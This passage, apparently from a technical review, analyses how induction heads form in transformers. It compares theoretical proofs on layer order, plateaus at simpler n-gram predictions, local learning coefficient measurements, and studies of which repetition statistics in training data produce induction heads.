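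Doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the wait. Experiments with different values of $N$ agreed with this, but they used the same three numbers, starting point of zero and perpendicular vectors as the theorem, so they only check the algebra. Power laws measured in less restricted models are a separate test.

### A worked example with 100 pairs

With $N = 100$, the equations give roughly the following course of training. Time is in gradient-flow units, so only the proportions matter.

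| Time | What happens | Query's attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | training starts | 0.5% | 1.000 |
| 70 | $\gamma$ reaches ½ | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 9,700 | $\beta$ reaches ½ | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 17,000 | $\alpha$ reaches ½ | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 25,000 | attention sharpens in both layers | rises steeply | falls steeply |

By the paper's definition, the induction head exists from time 17,000, but at that point only 0.8% of the last label's attention goes to its own item, and the query's attention to the correct label has risen only from 0.500% to 0.504%. The head has no useful effect for roughly another 8,000 time units, after which most of the loss disappears within a few hundred units.

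This doesn't change the scaling result, since the full wait is about $2.5N^2$ for large $N$. But the threshold of ½ is a poor guide to when the head starts to work. The example also shows that diluted uniform attention can cause a plateau and a sudden drop without a small random start. A longer context weakens the initial signal, much as smaller starting strengths do in the toy model.

### Three earlier proofs

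In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used character-level sequences that imitate text. Most characters follow one another as often as they do in a small Shakespeare collection. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters, each of which has the same successor throughout a sequence but a newly chosen one in the next sequence. After a trigger has occurred once, the model can predict its successor only from the context. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy, and a one-layer model with about 55%.

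In their theoretical analysis, Bietti and colleagues simplify the transformer by freezing its embeddings and value matrices at random values. They treat each remaining matrix as an associative memory, a sum of terms $v u^{\top}$ that each map one input vector $u$ to one output vector $v$. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the stored pairs barely interfere.

A gradient step on the output matrix stores associations between inputs and output characters. For each character $k$, the step takes the average input when $k$ is the right answer, subtracts the average input weighted by how strongly the model currently predicts $k$, and links the difference to the output $k$. Attention is still uniform, so each input is a mixture of the whole sequence. When a trigger character returns, the right answer $k$ is the character that followed it earlier, so $k$ is certain to be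 in the mixture, while other characters are no more common than usual. The difference therefore consists mostly of $k$ itself, and the matrix learns to copy characters from its input to its output.

Their theorem, stated informally in the main text, shows that three gradient steps build the whole circuit, one on the output matrix, one on the second layer's attention and one on the first layer's. The result covers an idealised case with unlimited data, and the researchers fixed the order of the steps in advance.

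*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a whole training run converges, not just a few steps. In the paper's task, each token depends on one earlier token, its parent, through a table of probabilities that changes with every sequence. The parent's position stays the same across sequences, and the model must learn it. When the parent is always the previous token, the solution is an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

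Nichani and colleagues use a transformer with only two trainable matrices. One determines where each position attends in the first layer, and the other determines which tokens match in the second. Copying to the output is built in. The matching matrix starts as the correct solution multiplied by a small number $\beta_0$. They train the first layer to completion before training the second.

They show that the gradient for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on mutual information, a measure of how much one token reveals about another. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain of tokens, so the direct parent reveals the most. If $I(i,j)$ is the mutual information between the tokens at $i$ and $j$, and $p$ is the parent of $i$, the push towards any other position $j$ is at most

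$$\tfrac{1}{2}I(i,p) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(i,j) < I(i,p)$$

and the right-hand side is the push towards the parent. Attention to the parent grows fastest and ends up within order $1/T$ of 100%, where $T$ is the sequence length. This explains why the first layer should settle on the immediately preceding token, a question that the item–label task hardly raises because its position vectors link each label to one item only.

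In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to tokens with several parents. Their model has several heads in the first layer, a feed-forward layer that chooses which combination of earlier tokens to compare, and a second attention layer with a single trainable number. They train the feed-forward layer first, then the first-layer heads, then the second attention layer. The result is a generalised induction head, which finds places where several preceding tokens match and averages what came next.

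The model does not always match on all the true parents. In a simple symmetric case, it chooses the set of positions $S$ with the highest value of

$$\log I(S) - |S| \log d$$

where $I(S)$ is the information those positions carry about the next token, $|S|$ is their number and $d$ is the vocabulary size. The second term is a penalty for long matches, which are rare in a sequence of limited length and so give poor estimates.

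### Which layer comes first

The proofs seem to contradict each other about the order:

| Source | Already in place at the start | Training schedule | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | random embeddings and value matrices, never trained | one step per matrix | output, second layer, first layer |
| Nichani and colleagues | output copying, weak matching | one layer at a time | first layer, second layer |
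| Chen and colleagues | output copying, weak matching, first-layer heads aimed at separate positions | one component at a time | feed-forward layer, first layer, second layer |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | nothing | everything together | output, second layer, first layer |

In both analyses, one part of the circuit gets no gradient while another part is zero. In the calculation by Nichani and colleagues, the first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so their first stage would change nothing if $\beta_0 = 0$. In the item–label equations, $\alpha$ likewise has no gradient while $\beta$ is zero.

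However, a weak match at the start is not enough to make the first layer learn first. In the item–label equations, $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\beta$ whenever $\beta$ is below 1, even if $\beta$ has a small head start. So the order in Nichani and colleagues' proof comes mainly from the schedule. The task could also matter, since both layers in Gibson and colleagues' Markov model get a weak direct gradient from the beginning, and each can start learning before the other has learned anything.

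The proof by Chen and colleagues depends more on initialisation. For three heads and three positions, it requires each head to begin with about 99% of its attention on its assigned position, a condition they describe as "slightly breaking the symmetry" between heads. Their experiment used a less strict condition, but the figure was still 91%. The second stage therefore sharpens heads that already attend mostly to their assigned positions.

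Chen and colleagues argue that the stages would also arise in joint training, because the components learn at very different speeds (exponential, polynomial and logarithmic). Their test only partly supports this. When they trained all the components together on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two, the model first gave more weight to the tokens two and three places back. It later switched to the previous two, and the loss dropped sharply, but those two tokens ended up with only about 60% of the weight.

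The evidence that the circuit is learned from the output backwards is better, because some of it does not depend on a schedule. Bietti and colleagues also froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, whereas the output matrix learned the right associations on its own. The second layer's attention also learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first layer's did with the second frozen. Training both together seemed to work better still.

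There is a further complication, which is that the answer depends on what one measures. Integrating the relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from their zero start gives

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

With 100 pairs, the last label puts half its attention on its own item when $\alpha \approx 5.3$ and $\beta \approx 3.5$. At that point, the query still puts only about 3% of its attention on the correct label. The first layer's attention pattern therefore becomes sharp before the second layer's, even though the second layer's weight is the first to pass ½. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns in checkpoints would correctly report that the previous-token head came before the induction head, although the second layer had started learning earlier.

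### Random weights, Adam and real text

None of these proofs covers a transformer that starts from random weights of ordinary size and trains all of them with Adam on natural text.

Starting from zero is meant to approximate starting from small random weights. Larger random weights lie well outside the 19-dimensional subspace, and the symmetry argument does not show that training would bring them into it. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the argument to several heads and layers, the usual language-modelling loss and a wider class of tasks. They use the fact that relabelling the tokens leaves such tasks unchanged, instead of using rotations. They prove that weights that start in a similar low-dimensional subspace stay there. They also observe in experiments, but do not prove, that other weights move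 towards it.

Random initial weights can also determine which heads form the circuit. Musat and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers of one head each, where any two layers could form an induction circuit. They varied two of the initial matching strengths and recorded which pair of layers formed the circuit. Small changes in these strengths could abruptly change the pair. A strong initial match between layers 2 and 3 tended to favour a circuit in those layers. However, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seemed to need a strong match between layers 2 and 3, although it doesn't use that match. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 holds back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

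Some evidence suggests that the final circuit does not depend on the idealisations. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also reports on a standard two-layer attention-only transformer, whose weights started at random and whose layers added their outputs in the usual way. The model was trained for 300 steps on sequences of eight pairs, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The same three components dominated its trained weights.

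We can infer little about timing from that result. The $N^2$ wait arises because the gradients for attention are tiny. Adam could compensate for much of the dilution because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. How much it compensates in practice would also depend on the noise in each batch, which is absent from a gradient averaged over all possible data.

Natural text breaks the symmetry itself, because words are not interchangeable and some follow each other often enough to be worth memorising. When Bietti and colleagues trained all their layers together, the model learned the general character frequencies faster than the successors of the triggers. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) mathematically analyses a transition of this kind, from n-grams (statistics of short runs of tokens) to an induction head, but only in a toy setting. It leaves the learning of more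 general induction heads to future work.

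## Simpler predictions that the model learns first

During its plateau, the Omniglot model was already splitting its probability between the two labels it had seen. Several other tasks have similar plateaus, where the loss stays at the level of a simpler prediction, which needs fewer working parts, until a more elaborate circuit takes over. This raises the question of why the loss stays there, and whether learning the simpler prediction first speeds up or delays the circuit's formation.

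### Counting tokens before counting pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task in which the simpler predictions are easy to write down. Each training sequence comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They draw a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence, so the model cannot memorise the table and has to estimate it from the sequence. Most of their chains have two or three states.

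In a blog post about the paper, Edelman and colleagues give this example, in which each digit is one of three states:

101120211011112

One could guess uniformly, or count how often each state has occurred (three times for 0, nine for 1 and three for 2). The best approach is to look only at what followed earlier 2s, because the current state is 2. The state 2 has a known successor twice, once 0 and once 1. If every transition table is equally likely in advance, the best estimate of the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is

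$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of transitions out of $i$ so far, and $k$ is the number of states. Here that gives 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

| Strategy | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Loss if 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| token counts (unigrams) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.61 |
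| pair counts (bigrams) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.92 |

The next state was in fact 0. Token counts did worse than uniform guessing on this token, although they do better on average.

A two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer can count pairs using the averaging induction head from Nichani and colleagues' proof. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

To see which strategy the model was using, they compared its predictions with those of each strategy throughout training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

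$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p$ is the strategy's prediction and $q$ the model's. It is zero when the two agree. In the example above, a model that still counted tokens would be about 0.12 nats away from the pair strategy.

The model's predictions started out uniform and soon came very close to those based on token counts. They stayed there for a long time, then switched rapidly to predictions based on pair counts. By the end, the attention patterns in both layers were those of an induction circuit. All ten randomly initialised runs went through the same stages, at somewhat different times. A one-layer transformer never improved on predictions based on token counts, even with ten times as much training.

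Predictions based on counts are easy to learn because they need only the copying part of the circuit, which also emerged first in the item–label analysis. An untrained head already averages the sequence, so the model only has to learn to pass this average on.

Edelman and colleagues saw four stages when they trained on chains in which the next state depends on the previous two. The model first gave every state equal probability, then based its predictions on the frequencies of single states, then of pairs, and finally of triples.

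### Whether counting first helps or hinders

Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. In some Markov chains, called doubly stochastic, all states are equally common in the long run, so predicting from their counts is no better than guessing uniformly. A model trained only on four-state chains of this kind skipped the intermediate plateau and formed an induction head. It also predicted ordinary chains quite well.

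They then added chains in which the next state does not depend on the current one, so that counting tokens is the best strategy. These chains made up a quarter of the new mixture. The comparison counted only the doubly stochastic sequences, which were the same in both conditions, so the model trained on the mixture got extra training that was not counted. Even so, its induction head formed later on average over ten random starts, though its final loss was slightly lower.

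Edelman and colleagues conclude that the simpler solution delays the induction head rather than helping it form. The delay is clear, but its cause is less certain. On the added chains, pair counts use only about a quarter of the evidence, so they are noisier than token counts, and a model that switches to pairs predicts slightly worse on those chains. The added data therefore make the simpler solution available and also make it slightly more accurate to keep. An earlier version of the experiment, which moved gradually from one kind of two-state chain to the other, has the same problem.

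The paper's mathematics does not settle the question either. It covers a simplified model in which one vector sets how far back the first layer looks and one matrix sets what the second layer matches. When both start at zero, the first gradient step changes only the matrix, which becomes a mixture of correct matching and uniform attention. In the second step, the first layer begins to favour the previous token. This order agrees with the other evidence that the circuit forms from the output backwards. But when the data mix the two kinds of chain, almost all of the first step's gradient comes from the chains where counting is optimal, so in this calculation those chains help to start the matching that the first layer later relies on.

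The preprint did offer an explanation for the delay, using a slightly different simplified model. In that model, the first layer initially learns to attend to the current token. Because matching has not yet formed, the model is in effect counting. The strong early pull towards the current token disappears when counts are uninformative. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it causes the delay in the full transformer.

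In the same work, the first layer also gives extra weight to tokens three, five and seven places back before it settles on the previous token, the only one useful in the finished circuit. The algebra in the preprint shows why for a symmetric two-state chain. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between neighbouring states, which is 0.6 if the chain repeats its state 80% of the time and −0.6 if it changes state 80% of the time. Across $n$ steps the correlation is $\lambda^n$, and the push towards looking back $n$ places is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{n+1}$ over all chains. For one place back, both chains contribute 0.36. For two, they contribute 0.216 and −0.216, which cancel. For three, both contribute about 0.13. Looking back three, five or seven places therefore gives a weaker version of the right answer. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in real transformers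 shortly before the induction head formed.

### Why the loss is nearly flat at a simpler solution

The toy loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ has its saddle at zero, where the model has learned nothing. A model that counts tokens is no longer at that point, so we need a further argument to explain why its gradient also almost vanishes.

Gibson and colleagues computed the landscape for their Markov model directly. For every pair of $\delta$ and $\beta$, they gave the model the best possible weights on four ingredients: the current state, the averages collected by each of the two heads, and an average of averages. When $\delta$ and $\beta$ are zero, both heads attend uniformly and the last three ingredients are only versions of token counts. The landscape is flat around that point and levels off again beyond the steep part where both numbers are about one.

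Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, prove a more general result for sequences in which the next token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens, again with a new table of probabilities for each sequence. For any $k$ up to $n$, the $k$-gram estimator finds earlier occurrences of the last $k-1$ tokens and predicts the next token from the frequencies of the tokens that followed them. With $k=1$ it counts single tokens, and with $k=2$ it counts pairs. They show that a two-layer transformer can implement each of these estimators, and that the gradient is almost zero at the weights that implement them.

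Suppose the true rule uses the two preceding tokens, but the model uses only the last one. The next token is 0 with probability 90% after "1 2" and 10% after "0 2". If the two cases are equally common, a model that uses only the 2 predicts 0 with probability 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low in the first case and 40 too high in the second. Raising this probability slightly helps in the first case and hurts equally in the second, and lowering it does the reverse, so neither change reduces the loss.

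At this solution, a small change in the weights can't make the prediction depend on the older token. For that, a first-layer head would have to fetch the token and the second layer would have to use it. In the construction by Varre and colleagues, the head outputs nothing and the second layer doesn't use its output, so changing either one alone has no effect. As at the level below, the effect depends on the product of two parts that are both missing. Positions that do not match the shorter history also get almost no attention, and softmax weights near zero have gradients near zero.

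The gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary". In a finite sequence, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities, which leaves some gradient. Their paper gives an exponential rate for how this error shrinks with sequence length. That seems too optimistic, because the average squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only as one over the number of observations. The limit is still zero, but real plateaus may be less flat than the stated rate implies.

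The theorem describes the loss landscape, but it does not establish whether training reaches these solutions, how long it stays there or how it leaves. Under further assumptions, the theorem also applies to solutions that match only the token two places back and ignore the previous one. In these random sequences, the older token is just as informative on average, so the theorem alone can't explain why a model learns to use the previous token first.

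Varre and colleagues observed learning in stages in one small transformer. It had two first-layer heads and was trained on sequences of 32 tokens from a five-token vocabulary, where each token depended on the previous two. Both heads first attended uniformly. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one was redundant. One head then moved to the token two places back, and the loss dropped again. Chen and colleagues' proof avoids this duplication by starting each head at a different position, but Varre and colleagues point out that this also removes the stages.

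### The local learning coefficient

Researchers know in advance which strategies to look for in the Markov task, but natural text offers too many candidates. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore tracked a property of the loss landscape that can be measured without specifying any strategy. Their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, was first circulated as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

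The property is degeneracy, which means that some changes to the weights leave the loss the same or almost the same. Take a solution $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves like

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (and has nothing to do with the correlation above). A lower value means a more degenerate landscape.

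For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = ½$. For $w^4$ it is ¼, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing. Steepness does not matter, since $100w^2$ also gives ½. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that the solution effectively depends on. The toy circuit has three weights, but near $a=b=c=1$ they can change in two independent ways without changing $abc$, so its coefficient is ½ instead of 3/2.

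In a real network the volume is impossible to compute, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they moved the weights randomly while pulling them back towards it, and measured the average rise in loss, which is smaller where the landscape is more degenerate. They then divided training at the points where the estimate levelled off.

Their language model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers used the estimates to divide training into five stages and looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages.

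| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows which. |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use position. |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed, and in-context learning improved. |
| after 17,000 | They found no significant change. |

The language model's simple solution stores pair statistics in its weights, averaged over the whole training set, whereas the model in the Markov task counts pairs afresh in each sequence. The language model can therefore predict pairs at step 900 without any induction head. At the end of the first stage, its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best that pair statistics allow.

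The heads that would later form the circuit also began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns were fully formed. Hoogland and colleagues measured this by how strongly the second-layer heads read from the directions that the first-layer heads write to. This also suggests that attention patterns alone show only part of how the circuit forms, and show it late.

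The local learning coefficient shows the boundaries between stages more clearly than the loss does. Most of these boundaries are barely visible in the language model's loss curve. Measures of curvature are not a good substitute for the coefficient, because the steepest directions dominate them. In a second model, which learned linear regression from examples in its context, curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries.

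The coefficient unexpectedly fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the model became simpler in some sense while the previous-token heads developed. Theories in which a network moves from saddle to saddle, each time to a more complex solution, do not predict this fall. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that it has to do with interaction between heads, but they have no full explanation.

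The method is seriously limited because the coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, and a model is normally not at one during training. The estimates were stable when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but no theory explains what they measure away from a minimum. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, how much the researchers smooth the curve, and how small a slope counts as level. However, the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds.

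A change in the coefficient also does not show what the model learned. Hoogland and colleagues had to search for matching changes with other measures, several of them from earlier work on induction heads, so they could have missed other changes in the same stages. Despite the word "drives" in the paper's title, the evidence shows only that the changes coincide, and the paper leaves a causal connection to future work.

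### A task with three circuits in succession

In the tasks so far, the last stage is an induction circuit, which copies an answer from the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the context does not contain the answer.

The experiment uses three sets of item–label pairs, called tasks. Each task assigns a label to each of 64 items, and the same item usually has different labels in different tasks. A sequence shows four items with their labels from one task, then a fifth item that is not among those four. To give the fifth item's label, the model has to work out the task from the examples and recall the label from its weights.

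A transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and an MLP at the end learned this in three jumps:

1. Both layers attended only to the fifth item. The model knew its possible labels but not the task, and accuracy was 30–40%.
2. The first layer attended to the labels in the examples, and accuracy rose to about 75%.
3. In the first layer each label attended to its own item, and in the second layer the fifth item attended to these labels. Accuracy reached 100%.

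It is not obvious why labels should help when the model ignores which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version, which has two tasks and in which each label belongs to only one item per task. The model then has two candidate labels for the fifth item. If one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. With $K$ items, their formula for the chance of this simplifies to $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess, so its accuracy is

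$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives 79% with 8 items but only 56% with 32, and models restricted to the second circuit matched these predictions almost perfectly. It also explains why the second phase disappeared from the main experiment when there were 128 or more items, since the labels alone then rule out almost nothing. It does not directly explain the 75% in the main experiment, where several items can share a label. Some labels are therefore more common in one task than in another, and the model could probably use this to guess the task.

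When the same set-up had only one task and the fifth item was always among the examples, the model formed an ordinary induction head in a single jump. The number of visible phases therefore depends on which partial solutions help on the training data. Minegishi and colleagues also found that the model skipped the early phases when the pairs were harder to memorise.

In the first layer of the final circuit, each label attends to its own item, as in an induction circuit for item–label pairs. The second layer then uses the combined pairs to infer the task, whereas an induction head would copy a label. The final circuit does not simply extend the intermediate one, because the first layer stops attending from the fifth item to the labels and the second layer later does this instead. In the Markov task, by contrast, the second layer's matching can start to form while the model's predictions still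 look like token counts.

The jumps became much less distinct when the model had two heads per layer. One head learned a circuit that ignored the context while the other learned one that used it fully, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly. Around step 30,000, the second head still passed through a pattern like the intermediate circuit, which was visible in its attention but not in the accuracy curve. Large language models have many heads per layer, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that their circuits form gradually.

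## Which repetitions in text produce induction heads

An induction head lowers the loss when a token recurs and is followed by the same token as before. Many of the artificial tasks described so far guarantee this, but ordinary text does not. For example, "the" recurs constantly, usually with a different word after it, while a character's first name may recur only a few times but have the same surname after it each time.

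*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, have appeared earlier in a context of about 4,000 tokens. This figure measures how often a model could find an earlier match, but not how often copying the token that followed the match would give the right prediction.

### Frequency and reliability

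Aoyama and colleagues measure the two separately. Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that have already occurred there. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens after which the same token comes as before. If $c(w)$ counts how often token $w$ occurs in a context of $n$ tokens, and $c(b)$ counts how often a pair $b$ of neighbouring tokens occurs, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

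In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those repeats keep their successor, since B follows both As and F follows both Es. The other two do not, because C follows the first B but E follows the second, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 0.5.

Both measures rise with the length of the context, and they differ a good deal between collections of text. These are the averages for contexts of 1,024 tokens, split with GPT-2's tokenizer:

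| Collection | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 46% | 14% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 53% | 29% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 55% | 30% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 67% | 54% |

The tokenizer matters too. One with a small vocabulary breaks more words into pieces, and the pieces recur more often than whole words would.

### Filtering natural text

Aoyama and colleagues mostly used a two-layer model with about 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. They first varied repetition in natural text. Adding or deleting pairs of words would have broken the sentences, so they cut CC-100 into short chunks and chose among them to fix the share that contained at least one repeated pair.

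When a larger share of the chunks contained a repeated pair, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and the induction heads were stronger at the end of training. No induction heads formed when the share was only 30%. The share had no significant effect on when the rise began, which depended on batch size and context length in the other runs. But the reported statistics imply only seven runs for this comparison, and the correlation between the share and the start of the rise was −0.64, so an effect on timing is still quite possible.

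A drawback of selecting chunks without any repeated pair is that they probably also differ from the rest in subject and style, because lists, names and boilerplate tend to repeat.

### A grid of 60 models

The second experiment avoids this problem with generated text. Aoyama and colleagues counted which token follows which in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated 64-token sequences from these statistics. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, they imposed a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained one model for each combination of ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9).

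At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when the reliability was 0.3 or more, but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even when the frequency was 0.9. Writing $f$ for frequency and $r$ for reliability, the researchers fitted this formula to the best prefix-matching score in each model:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln f + 1.251 \ln r + 2.322)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

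Setting the score to ½ gives the boundary

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

which requires a reliability of 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.20 at 0.5.

The boundary marks a predicted score of one half, which already indicates a strong head. Weaker heads can form at lower predicted scores, which is why the grid has heads at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, although the middle value seems to contradict this. The formula predicts a score of about 0.24 there, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score only about 0.02. The curve is therefore a poor guide to where the first weak heads appear. Its accuracy beyond the 60 models it was fitted to is also unknown.

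The curve fails for CC-100 itself. In contexts of 64 tokens, its average frequency is 17% and its average reliability only 7%, yet induction heads form when a model trains on such contexts. At that frequency, the curve puts the boundary at a reliability of about 30%, or 23% after adjusting for the grid having repeats only in the second half of each sequence.

### Why reliability counts for more

In the fitted formula, the weight on reliability is more than twice the weight on frequency. A simple calculation shows why one would expect this. Suppose that without looking back, the model gives the old successor of a repeated token a probability of $q$. Once it can copy, the best it can do is to raise this probability to the reliability $r$ and scale the others down to fit. The average saving per repeated token, in nats, is

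$$r \ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.05$, copying saves 0.02 nats per occurrence at a reliability of 0.1, 0.32 at 0.3, and 2.38 at 0.9. The total saving is proportional to frequency, so text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 offers about 13 times the saving of text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1. If the reliability is no higher than $q$, copying saves nothing at any frequency.

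However, the grid probably exaggerates the difference, because swapping the frequency and reliability changes the number of repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues say the number stays the same, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, but in their published sampling algorithm each successful copy adds another repeated token, which may in turn be followed by its old successor. High reliability therefore produces long copied runs. With a nominal frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, about 46% of the tokens in the second half should be repeats, which gives more than four times as many repeated pairs as the swapped setting.

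The same calculation suggests why CC-100 does better than its averages would predict. The saving grows much faster than the reliability, so a few very reliable repeats save more than many mediocre ones. If 5% of repeated tokens had a reliability of 90% and the rest only about 3%, the average would still be 7%, but the possible saving would be around 30 times what it is when every repeat has a reliability of 7%. Names and technical terms in natural text are presumably among the very reliable repeats. Reliability doesn't vary this way in the generated text, because the algorithm gives every repeated token the same chance of being followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this is a sensible way to imitate language.

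### Repetition in artificial languages

In the third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the statistics of CC-100 with nine artificial Markov processes, to see which other properties of language matter. They varied three:

- **Local dependency** means that the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories** are groups of tokens with similar successors, as nouns or verbs have in a real language.
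- **The marginal distribution** is how common each token is overall. It was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

Without local dependency all tokens have the same successors, so categories make no sense, and this leaves nine combinations instead of twelve.

| Frequency and reliability | Processes that produced induction heads, by prefix-matching score |
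|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | none |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | only the Zipfian one with local dependency and categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | all six with local dependency |

The shape of the distribution and the categories thus made a difference only near the boundary. Only the process most like natural language produced induction heads there. This is consistent with the grid, where text based on CC-100 produced heads at the same setting.

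The three processes without local dependency failed even at (0.9, 0.9), which is odd because copying would almost always be right there after a repeated token. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the model may not learn to use earlier tokens at all if the current token doesn't help predict the next one. But that condition held only in the original process, before they imposed the repeats. In the training data, the next token did depend on earlier ones.

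In some of these runs, individual heads still raised the logit of the correct token and the model still continued repeated sequences, so the model was evidently copying without attending to the usual position. A head could, for instance, read the token from a later position that another head had already moved it to, but nobody has tested this. The result therefore shows that local dependency was necessary for the standard attention pattern in this set-up, but not that it was necessary for copying.

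### Tracing a head back to its training data

The approach in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* runs in the opposite direction, from an induction head back to the natural text that helped to build it. The researchers used an influence function, a statistical estimate of how a quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$, it is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

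Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $f$ measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it corrects for directions in which the loss curves steeply. Training on $z$ moves the weights against $\nabla L(z)$, so the influence is positive if this improves the head's copying. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers approximated $H$ and considered only the head's own weights.

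Because of this restriction, the scores leave out a sample's contribution to building the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on. The formula also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is clearly false during the phase change. The scores are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

The samples with the highest scores were full of repetition, and much of their text was not prose. They included XML files with long encoded strings, computer code, LaTeX formulas, database rows, and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of samples with positive scores accounted for up to half the total influence. In OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, the top samples were more often repeated templates, such as lists of episodes or tables of months and values.

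The researchers tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored about a million samples from around the phase change and selected the top 100,000. The induction head formed later when they removed these samples' gradients, and sooner when they inserted extra copies. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. Samples selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but affected other kinds of heads much less.

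Repetition alone does not explain these results. The researchers also inserted samples that matched the selected ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and subject area, but these had a weaker effect. The length of the copied runs or the distance between repeats might account for the difference, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

They also had a language model find patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Inserting this text raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10–16%, with no detectable harm to general language modelling or factual recall. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model worked better than patterns found with the larger model (9.8% against 2.6%). This suggests models of different sizes learn from much the same structures.

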